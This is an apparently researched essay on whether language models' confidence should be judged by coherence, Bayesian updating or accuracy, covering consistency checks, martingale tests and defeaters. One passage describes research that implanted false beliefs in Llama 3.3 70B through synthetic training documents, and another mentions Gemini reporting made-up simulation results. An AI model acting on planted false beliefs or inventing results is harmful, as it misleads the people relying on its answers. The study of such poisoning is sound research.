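The philosopher James M. Joyce published the original version of this argument in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. Later proofs cover every continuous score that, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected result only when they report what they believe. Under any such score, each incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that does better in every possible world, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

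However, the theorem doesn't say which coherent forecast is right:

| Probability of the claim and of its negation | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (incoherent) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 (incoherent) | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

Whether 0.5 or 0.9 is the better forecast for the claim depends only on the facts. If the claim is true, the incoherent forecast in the fourth row also scores much better than the coherent one in the second row. Only the similar forecast in the last row is sure to beat the fourth-row forecast, and it does so by just 0.005. Making a slightly incoherent model coherent may therefore improve its accuracy very little.

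Some philosophers also doubt that Bayes' rule is the only sensible way to revise beliefs. Igor Douven argues that Bayesians have been too quick to reject some forms of inference to the best explanation, such as those that give extra confidence to a hypothesis that explains the evidence well. Pettigrew (2020), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, replies with practical and accuracy-based arguments that Bayes' rule is the only correct response to evidence.

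### Do language models learn from context as Bayesians do?

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. Several groups have proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference, meaning that the model infers the hidden process that produced the examples and predicts accordingly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this proposal in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property.

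They imagine a drug company that is testing a headache treatment on 100 patients. Halfway through, it has 50 results and asks a language model to generate the other 50, so that it can decide whether to stop early. The order of the patients doesn't matter, and the invented patients contain no information about the drug that wasn't in the first 50 results. The model's prediction for patient 51 should therefore match its prediction for patient 100, averaged over all the patients it might invent in between. If $Z_i$ is the result for patient $i$, then for any number $n$ of real results and any $k$,

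$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

If the two sides differ, the model has changed its prediction by talking to itself. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the models received 50 flips of a biased coin and continued the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models continued for 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They concluded that in-context learning in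 these models is not Bayesian.

The long runs are the weakest part of this evidence, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each flip, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem and relied mainly on short runs. The evidence is also limited because few people use a language model to continue a series of coin flips.

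Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. Using a method called prompted predictive resampling, they prompt a model to list 100 answers to the same question, each chosen at random in proportion to how likely the model thinks each option is. A model that is 70% sure of B should write B on about 70 lines. As the model writes, the researchers record the exact probability it assigns to each option on the next line. These probabilities can vary between lists, but their average over many lists should be the same on line 10 as on line 1.

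On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average for Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that the early answers give the model evidence of its own uncertainty. A list of B, B, B, B indicates near-certainty and a mixed list indicates doubt. Once the list is long enough, the model's next answers follow the same mix.

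They tried two remedies. One is seeding: they ask the question in the usual way several times and put those answers at the top of the list. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, so that it starts where it would have settled. Both reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and the combination worked best. (Seeding also helped the larger OLMo-3.1-32B.)

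Less drift did not always mean better answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| List of answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

This Brier score adds up the errors for all five options, so it isn't comparable with the earlier scores for a single confidence number. The unseeded list stabilized but was still wrong half the time. Using five seeds restored the accuracy but left calibration worse than for an ordinary answer. Fine-tuning with seeds improved both error scores here, but with OLMo-3-7B the Brier score was slightly worse than an ordinary answer's on two of the three question sets. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property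 is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

One group found trouble late in the sequence and the other found it early. The starting points probably explain some of this difference. The coin experiment began with 50 real flips in the prompt, which supplied some of the evidence that was missing when the list of answers began with nothing.

Both experiments test whether a model's confidence stays the same on average when it gets no new evidence. Its own earlier answers are not new evidence about the question, so they shouldn't change its confidence on average, whereas an oil report is evidence and should change it, usually by a lot. A model could pass this test while ignoring evidence altogether, because one that always answered 20% would satisfy the martingale property perfectly. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, used in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*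 (2026), avoids this problem by correlating a model's changes in belief with the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

### When the evidence comes from outside

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models outside evidence and compared their answers with exact Bayesian ones. To check first whether the models had coherent probabilities to update, they asked Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B about related future events and looked for sets of answers that a bookmaker could exploit. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found such sets in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and type of violation. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These models seem able to make their probabilities fit together when all of them are in the same chat, but don't seem to carry one consistent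 set from chat to chat.

For the updating test, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments. The prompt gave the prior for each class and the probabilities needed to work out how likely every result was, so there was a single correct posterior. The proteins did not exist, so the models could not have memorized the answer. Five open models answering without reasoning, including Phi-4 and Gemma-4-31B, made large errors after a few experiments. On average, the probability they ended up giving the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

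Reasoning greatly improved accuracy. The three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when using it, regardless of how many experiments they were given, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian at identifying the protein. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, where the posterior has no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed but couldn't run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its errors nearly disappeared.

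This is strong evidence that language models can follow Bayes' rule. Because the two modes gave different results, a finding for a model without reasoning may not hold for the same model with it. But the protein prompts supplied the probabilities, so the models only had to combine them correctly. Filbry and colleagues also ran a game of twenty questions about animals, in which the models had to judge for themselves how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped there too, but less. With it, Gemma-4-31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. The game didn't test whether those judgements were right. Evidence such as an inspection report doesn't come with a likelihood ratio, and a model that takes a ratio of 2 to be 4 will reach the wrong answer even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

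## The view that models should be judged by accuracy, not coherence

A doctor who consults a language model wants the right diagnosis and well-calibrated confidence in it. According to the third view, a model only needs to provide these, and it doesn't matter how its confidence changed along the way. Following Bayes' rule perfectly doesn't help the patient if the diagnosis is wrong or the confidence is poorly calibrated.

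### Coherent and useless, incoherent and good

A forecaster that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question, whatever the evidence, would give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Because its beliefs never change, it would satisfy the martingale property and never lose confidence when it received supporting evidence. If half the claims were true, it would also be perfectly calibrated. But its Brier score would be 0.25 on any set of questions, which *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats as the score of random guessing.

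Paleka and colleagues use ten consistency checks, and the 50% forecaster passes seven of them. One that it fails is the rule for conditional probabilities:

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The left side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the right side is 0.5. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a bad forecaster could pass a single check this way, but expect it to be hard to pass many "without a consistent world model". However, the forecaster can pass all ten with a small change. It can treat every basic question as a separate fair coin toss, giving 25% to two claims both being true and 75% to at least one being true. Its forecasts still contain no information about which claims are true. Because it treats the basic questions as independent, its probabilities stay consistent even though it doesn't update on evidence.

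The next table compares this forecaster with two others. All three give probabilities for a true claim, that cakes usually bake at about 350°F, and for its negation.

| Forecaster | Claim (true) | Negation (false) | Total | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Believes that cakes bake at 450°F | 5% | 95% | 100% | 0.9025 |
| Knows the temperature, but its answers vary | 95% | 15% | 110% | 0.0125 |

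Only the best forecaster fails the negation check. It is about 90% sure of the claim, but one run gave 95% and the other, in effect, 85%. Paleka and colleagues accept that some variation is harmless, such as an election model giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They therefore measure each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts, and count it as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%.

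The third forecaster's value is 0.03, so it still fails. It does worse than a forecaster that answers 50% and 60%, even though both pairs of answers total 110%, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Subtracting five percentage points from each answer would make the third forecaster coherent and, as the accuracy argument guarantees, improve its Brier score, but only from 0.0125 to 0.01. The first two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.65, but the negation check doesn't distinguish them.

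Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting its answers to related questions to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

### False beliefs that fit together

The believer in 450°F is based on a real experiment. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described a world where a false claim was true. They did this for 24 claims, one at a time, and then asked the model questions that never mentioned the claim. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

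For most claims, the model's answers were usually consistent with the falsehood. The beliefs mostly survived a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, and four turns of debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the model's probabilities were coherent, but a consistency check will find few inconsistencies when answers agree this widely.

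The exceptions were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Inconsistency is much more likely to expose a false belief that conflicts with many true ones than a plausible mistake about an oven.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something that met a criterion, then asked each model whether its own output met it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This pattern held only when comparing different models, so a user can't use it to decide which of one model's answers to distrust. A general tendency to say yes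 may also explain part of the agreement.

There is also a proof that one coherence rule cannot pick out knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to find what a model knows from its internal activations, without any answer key. The method takes each question with "Yes" attached and again with "No" attached, and looks for a feature that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1. It minimises

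$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the negation check. The second rules out always answering 50%, which would otherwise get a perfect score, by giving it a penalty of 0.25.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect score of zero. For example, a feature could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the feature has nothing to do with truth.

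The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the method finds them. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word instead. Chinchilla is an old model, but the proof doesn't depend on which model is used.

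### When agreement is a sign of truth

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. They often use "coherence" to mean that several claims support one another, which this section calls mutual support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes this from obeying the rules of probability. Two impossibility results show that stronger mutual support does not always make a set of reports more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

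The result in Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, concerns two witnesses who say the same thing. Suppose they independently name the same suspect, and each is either completely reliable or picks a name at random. If $h$ is the prior probability that this suspect is guilty and $r$ is the probability that a witness is reliable, the posterior is

$$\frac{\left(h + r(1-h)\right)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

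| | One of ten suspects | One of three suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 10% | 33% |
| After both reports, if each witness has a 5% chance of being reliable | 21% | 40% |
| After both reports, if each witness has a 60% chance of being reliable | 97% | 94% |

Agreement on one name out of ten is more striking than agreement on one from a shorter list, because two guessers would rarely both pick it. This outweighs the name's low prior probability when the witnesses have a good chance of being reliable, but not when they are probably guessing.

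A measure of mutual support depends only on what the witnesses report and how probable it was beforehand, so it must rank the two columns the same way in both of the last rows. Ranking the ten-suspect case higher is wrong when the witnesses are probably guessing, and ranking the three-suspect case higher is wrong when they are probably reliable. Olsson proves that the only measures that avoid this problem give every such case the same score, which makes them useless here.

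Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, a result they first published in a 2003 book, consider three different statements from three sources. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the statements are false, and let $x$ be 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of each report. The probability that all three are true is then

$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}$$

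| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, if each report's ratio is 10 | All true, if each report's ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true, but which one ends up more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. Olsson objects that a coherence measure could avoid this example by giving the two sets equal scores. Bovens and Hartmann would rather give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked.

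Agreement can still be useful evidence despite these two results. If witnesses are independent and each does better than guessing, their agreement always raises the probability of what they agree on. With ten suspects and a 5% chance that each witness is reliable, one report raises the probability from 10% to 14.5%, and a second matching report raises it to 21%. The probability would stay at 14.5% if the second witness merely copied the first, and at 10% if both were known to be guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions simulations in which sets of claims with more mutual support were usually also more probable, by almost all established measures of that support.

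Independence is the hard condition for a language model to meet, because all its answers come from the same weights and training documents. Slocum and colleagues' model gave matching answers about ovens, kitchens and budgets because the same false documents had shaped them all, so their agreement added little evidence that any of them was true.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

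A theorem about hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs, also seems to support the sceptics. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a countable list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time and can check what a language model outputs. It has no time limit, but it must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever outputs a falsehood.

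Suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others only those up to some number are true. The model outputs every statement, so it is truthful only in the first world. Suppose the detector has received statements 1 to 1,000 and labels the model truthful. If only those 1,000 are true, it will keep receiving them forever, so it must eventually change the label to be correct. But then statement 1,001 may appear, and the same thing can happen again with a longer list. No detector is guaranteed to settle on the right label in all these worlds.

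Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which world it is in from true statements alone. This requires every world to have a finite set of telltale truths that are never all true in a world with strictly fewer truths. Few collections of worlds meet this condition. (Their own illustration, in which the truths are the multiples of some unknown number, does meet it, although they present it as impossible. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the unknown number. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

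Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If statement 1,001 is labelled "false" and the model outputs it, the detector can conclude that the model produces false statements. This procedure works for every countable collection of worlds, provided every statement eventually arrives with a correct label.

The theorem doesn't apply to coherence tests. Its model has no prompts or confidence scores, only a set of statements that it outputs. In the proof, "consistent" means that a possible world fits the true examples seen so far. The theorem also requires a correct verdict in every possible world, whereas a coherence test is meant to catch only some errors. If a model asserts both a claim and its negation, we know without any examples that one of them is false. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem supports the sceptics better because it applies directly to the negation rule.

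### Judging support is a kind of labelling

Coherence tests are only partly label-free, although people often describe them that way because the tests need no answer key. To test whether confidence rises with support, someone must first label the added item as supporting the claim, given everything the model has already read. An engineer who can judge how strongly metal particles point to a worn bearing, and whether the vibration log adds anything, already knows much of what they need to diagnose the pump.

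Even the simpler checks need this kind of judgement. Fluri and colleagues require that a person be able to verify how the questions are related. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write thousands of related questions, then made another language-model call to reject faulty sets, such as those in which the second question was not the negation of the first. Any faulty set that is not rejected can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent.

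But such labels are often much easier to get than answers. In Fluri and colleagues' example, anyone can see, without knowing the tournament's result, that Argentina cannot win the World Cup unless it survives the group stage. The martingale check needs neither labels nor answers, because it uses only the model's own probabilities. The objection is therefore much stronger against monotonicity tests than against the martingale check.

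Judging a model by accuracy is difficult when nobody knows the correct answers. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions about events up to 2028, and nobody could compute a Brier score for those in 2024. Some questions can never be resolved. If a judge denies bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime while free. In such cases, a consistency check can still show that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though not which one.

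A probability can be wrong by only a small amount. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 110%, at least one is off by five points or more. The coherence check proves nothing beyond that about the accurate forecaster in the cake example, whose Brier score was 0.0125. A total of 180% would prove an error of at least 40 points, which is large enough to be a concern.

### Where the three views part

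The three views often lead to different judgements of the same behaviour. The Brier scores for the pump are averages over many pumps for which the evidence is the same, and half of the pumps have worn bearings.

| Behaviour | Confidence should rise with support | Confidence should follow Bayes' rule | Confidence should be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oil report moves confidence from 20% to 25%, not 50% | Acceptable | Too small a change | Brier score of 0.31 instead of 0.25 |
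| A copy of the oil report moves confidence from 50% to 80% | Acceptable if someone labelled the copy as support | Wrong, because nothing new arrived | Brier score of 0.34 instead of 0.25 |
| The forecaster treats every question as a separate coin toss | Acceptable if the rule only forbids falls | Coherent, however much it ignores | Brier score of 0.25, the same as guessing |
| The forecaster gives 95% to a true claim and 15% to its negation | No objection | Incoherent | Brier score of 0.0125, which is excellent |

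They disagree about these points of principle:

- **Whether incoherence is a fault in itself.** Bayesians hold that it is. On the accuracy view, it matters only if it makes the answers worse.
- **Who decides what counts as support.** A monotonicity test relies on whoever labelled the evidence. A Bayesian test can use the model's own probabilities, or likelihood ratios given in the prompt. An accuracy score needs neither.
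- **What to do when nobody knows the answer.** The first two views allow a test today, while the accuracy view has to wait or rely on similar questions with known answers.

Experiments can settle the points of fact:

- How often information that looks like support really makes a claim more probable, given what the model has already read.
- Whether models become more confident because of the evidence or because the prompt has become longer or more insistent.
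- Whether incoherent answers are wrong more often than coherent ones. If they are, someone who cares only about accuracy still has a good reason to test for coherence.

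## When more supporting evidence should not raise confidence

Evidence that seems to support a claim can leave it no more probable, or even make it less probable, given what the reader already knows. A model should then keep its confidence unchanged in the first case and lower it in the second. A test that counts only a rise in confidence as correct will mark both responses wrong.

### Reports that share a source

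The pump model's confidence that a bearing is worn is 50% after the oil report, and it should stay there if a second report just repeats the first. A model that multiplied its odds by 4 for each of four such copies would reach 99.6% confidence from one oil sample.

Often the reader can't tell whether a second report is a copy. Let $c$ be the probability that the second inspector copied the first. Otherwise, the inspector tested a fresh sample, which shows particles 80% of the time if the bearing is worn and 20% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a second report of particles is then

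$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}$$

| Probability that the second report is a copy | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A copied report adds no support, so a model can ignore it without violating monotonicity. A model that stays at 50% also obeys the weaker rule that confidence should never fall. But test designers must then find out where each report came from, and the text may not reveal it. Two news articles can draw on the same press release without mentioning it. Kendall's tau would also give a model that correctly ignored the copies a lower score than one that counted them all.

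### Facts that count against a claim together

Copies of the same evidence add no support, and even two different pieces of evidence that each support a claim can support it less together than either does alone. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon retells an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in which ten players enter a chess tournament, each equally likely to win.

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
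|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five of the ten players are men, so the probability that a man wins is 50%. If you learn only that a local player won, it rises to 60%, because three of the five local players are men. It also rises to 60% if you learn only that a junior won. But if you learn both, the probability falls to 33%, because only one of the three local juniors is a man. Salmon imagines two scientists who test the same hypothesis in separate laboratories and each get a positive result. They can't safely conclude that the two results together support the hypothesis.

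The drop can be much larger. Suppose a factory has records of 100 failures of another type of pump. A worn seal usually makes this pump either overheat or leak, while a cracked casing tends to make it do both.

| Signs | Failures | Failures with a worn seal |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating only | 30 | 24 |
| Leak only | 30 | 24 |
| Both | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 |

The prior probability of a worn seal is 50%. Overheating raises it to 65% (26 of 40 cases), and so does a leak, but the two signs together lower it to 20%.

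On its own, a leak has a likelihood ratio of 1.86, so it is evidence for a worn seal. Among the pumps that overheated, though, a leak appears in 2 of the 26 with a worn seal and in 8 of the other 14. That gives a ratio of 0.13, so a leak in an overheated pump is evidence against a worn seal. A model that treated the two signs as independent would multiply the odds by 1.86 for each sign and arrive at 78%, when the right answer is 20%. If a tester had labelled each sign separately as support, that model would pass and a model that answered 20% would fail.

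Salmon also describes a medical test that supports two claims while making it less likely that at least one of them is true. Before the test, a patient has a 50% chance of viral pneumonia, a 50% chance of bacterial pneumonia and a 2% chance of both, so the chance of pneumonia is 50 + 50 − 2, or 98%. The test is good at detecting the rare patients who have both. A positive result raises the chance of each type to 90% and the chance of both to 89%, so the chance of pneumonia falls to 90 + 90 − 89, or 91%. A tester who correctly labels the result as support for viral pneumonia therefore can't assume that it also supports the broader claim that the patient has pneumonia.

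Salmon admits to having no real case of this from the history of science, and suggests that scientists must know something more about their evidence that rules such cases out. Independence would rule out the pump example. If two findings are independent both among cases where the claim is true and among cases where it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two supporting findings always support the claim together. Defenders of monotonicity could limit their rule to findings of this kind. That would be reasonable, but it would exclude much real evidence, which isn't independent in this way. For example, two drugs that each improve a patient's chances of recovery can be dangerous in combination.

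### Agreement that is too good to be true

Sources can also fail to be independent because a hidden fault affects all of them. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a group that includes the police's suspect. The parade may be biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description.

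Take a simplified version. The suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair parade, each witness independently picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. But 1% of parades are rigged, and then every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. If $n$ witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.6^n}{0.02 + 0.99 \times (0.6^n + 0.1^n)}$$

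| Unanimous witnesses | Guilt, if no parade is ever rigged | Guilt, if 1% of parades are rigged | Probability that this parade was rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 85% | 3% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 90% | 21% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 62% | 77% |

Ten witnesses at a fair identity parade would rarely all pick the suspect, even a guilty one, because each has only a 60% chance of doing so. As more witnesses agree, rigging soon becomes the better explanation, and a rigged parade provides no evidence about guilt.

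The fourth identification is the first to lower the probability of guilt, from 95% to 93%. Once three witnesses have picked the suspect, a fourth will do so with probability 62% if the suspect is guilty and 92% if the suspect is innocent, because an innocent suspect picked by three witnesses is probably in a rigged parade. If the fourth witness didn't pick the suspect, the probability of guilt would rise to 99%, because a single dissent proves that the parade wasn't rigged.

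Gunn and colleagues use more realistic figures, based on experiments with staged crimes. Their witnesses pick the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. In a biased identity parade, they pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. With bias in 1% of parades, the probability of guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even with bias in one parade in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if its judges, usually 23 in a capital case, unanimously found him guilty.

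The exact numbers depend on how the fault works. Gunn and colleagues note that if a faulty method still distinguishes slightly between guilt and innocence, confidence will fall and then rise again as the number of results grows. They also assume that a biased identity parade affects every witness, although the police might run it properly for some of them.

As with the leak, a defender of monotonicity can say that the fourth identification was not support, given the first three. But then a tester can't label every "a witness picks the suspect" as support in advance, because the same act counts for guilt when the first three witnesses do it and against guilt when the fourth does.

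### Weak arguments from someone who should have better ones

Too much agreement among witnesses at an identity parade is suspicious. An advocate's case can also arouse suspicion if it offers too little evidence. For example, if a mathematics teacher recommends a student for a mathematics degree and writes only that the student is punctual, readers will wonder why the letter doesn't mention mathematics.

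In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, whether an applicant called James should get a place to study mathematics. When James's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", the ratings fell. The same words raised the ratings when they followed strong praise of his mathematical ability. They had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term.

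Harris and colleagues explain all three results by treating silence as evidence. Silence about a student's ability counts against it if the writer would be more likely to stay silent about a weak student than about a strong one. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that James is good at mathematics, which gives odds of 1.5. His punctuality is slight support, with a ratio of 1.2. The teacher would leave out his ability 40% of the time if he were good and 80% of the time if he weren't, so the silence has a ratio of 0.5. Together these give

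$$1.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

or a probability of 47%. The tutor would probably not mention mathematics either way, so the silence has a ratio of about 1 and the probability rises to 64%. If the teacher has already praised James's mathematics, there is no silence to interpret and the remark about punctuality can only help.

Harris and colleagues also asked the participants how likely the writer would be to mention James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. Ratings predicted from these answers correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, which is a moderate fit, though the researchers did not adjust the formula to get it.

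*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game in which everyone can see how strong the evidence is. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. A contestant, who can see all five sticks and wins money if the judge says "longer", reveals one that is 6 inches long.

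Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches. Before seeing a stick, the judge should give "longer" a probability of 47%, which is below half because the average is sometimes exactly 5. Seeing a 6-inch stick drawn at random raises this to 54%. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, a 6-inch stick means the other four are 6 inches or less, and the probability falls below 3%.

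Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people which stick they expected a contestant to show, then had them judge. About two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. Among people who then saw weak evidence, those who had expected the strongest had an average belief in the contestant's side of 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the others averaged 50.1. This fits the idea that people lower their confidence because they think about how the contestant chose the evidence. However, the study didn't control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

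Weak evidence sometimes lowers people's confidence when it should not. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that people who received weak evidence for a prediction could consider it less likely than people who received none (Brown University, 2011). In one of their examples, participants judged before the 2010 United States elections how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some first read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

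The researchers' explanation is that people given a weak reason focus on it and neglect the others, while people given no reason think of better ones themselves. According to Medical Xpress (2011), the effect also appeared when people had money at stake, and other people who saw such evidence on its own rated it as positive. This is a bias, because an endorsement in Colorado doesn't make the other reasons to expect a Republican victory any weaker.

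It can be hard to tell the rational response from the bias, because a participant may also wonder why a researcher would mention such a weak fact. The best way to separate them is to keep the evidence the same and change what people know about its source. If a fact they know was chosen at random still lowers their confidence, the reason can't be that an advocate offered nothing stronger.

A defender of monotonicity can say that the full evidence was "his mathematics teacher, writing to recommend him, said only that he is punctual", not just "James is punctual", and that the full evidence isn't support. This is right, but it means that a tester must consider the whole message, including who selected it and why, when labelling it as support. If a language model becomes less confident after a user offers one poor argument, this alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned well about the user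 or neglected everything else it knew.

### Information that undercuts an earlier reason

Some information removes support that the model had already counted and, unlike the new items in the cases so far, doesn't resemble support itself. Philosophers call such information a defeater, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, without being a reason to think the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. The friend's remark removes the reason to believe Herbert, but it isn't evidence that all swans are white.

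The pump model can meet both kinds after the oil report has raised its confidence from 20% to 50%:

| What the model learns next | Confidence in a worn bearing |
|---|---|
| The oil sample came from a different pump | 20% |
| There is a 50% chance that it came from a different pump | 35% |
| An engineer looked at the bearing and it seemed intact (likelihood ratio 1/20) | 5% |

The first two are undercutting defeaters, which can cancel some or all of the oil report's effect but can't lower confidence below the original 20%. The engineer's observation is a rebutting defeater, which can lower it below 20%. (The second figure assumes that 32% of the other pumps have particles in their oil.)

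A defeater can be defeated too. If the laboratory finds that the sample did come from the right pump, confidence should return from 20% to 50%. The sentence "the laboratory labels its samples correctly" is strong support for a worn bearing once the oil report has been given and doubted, though it would have been irrelevant before the report. Someone who labels each sentence in isolation will therefore miss some support and see support where there is none.

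Reasoning of this kind follows a logic called "non-monotonic" because, unlike in deduction, adding premises can undo a conclusion. A deductive conclusion still follows when you add more premises, so the set of conclusions can only grow. Someone who has seen many white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are white, but must withdraw the conclusion after seeing a black one, even though every earlier observation was correct. Strasser and Antonelli (2024), in *Non-monotonic logic*, describe the field as the study of conclusions that reasoners reserve the right to retract when they learn more. Pollock reports that AI researchers adopted the name in the early 1980s, when they rediscovered an idea that philosophers were already using.

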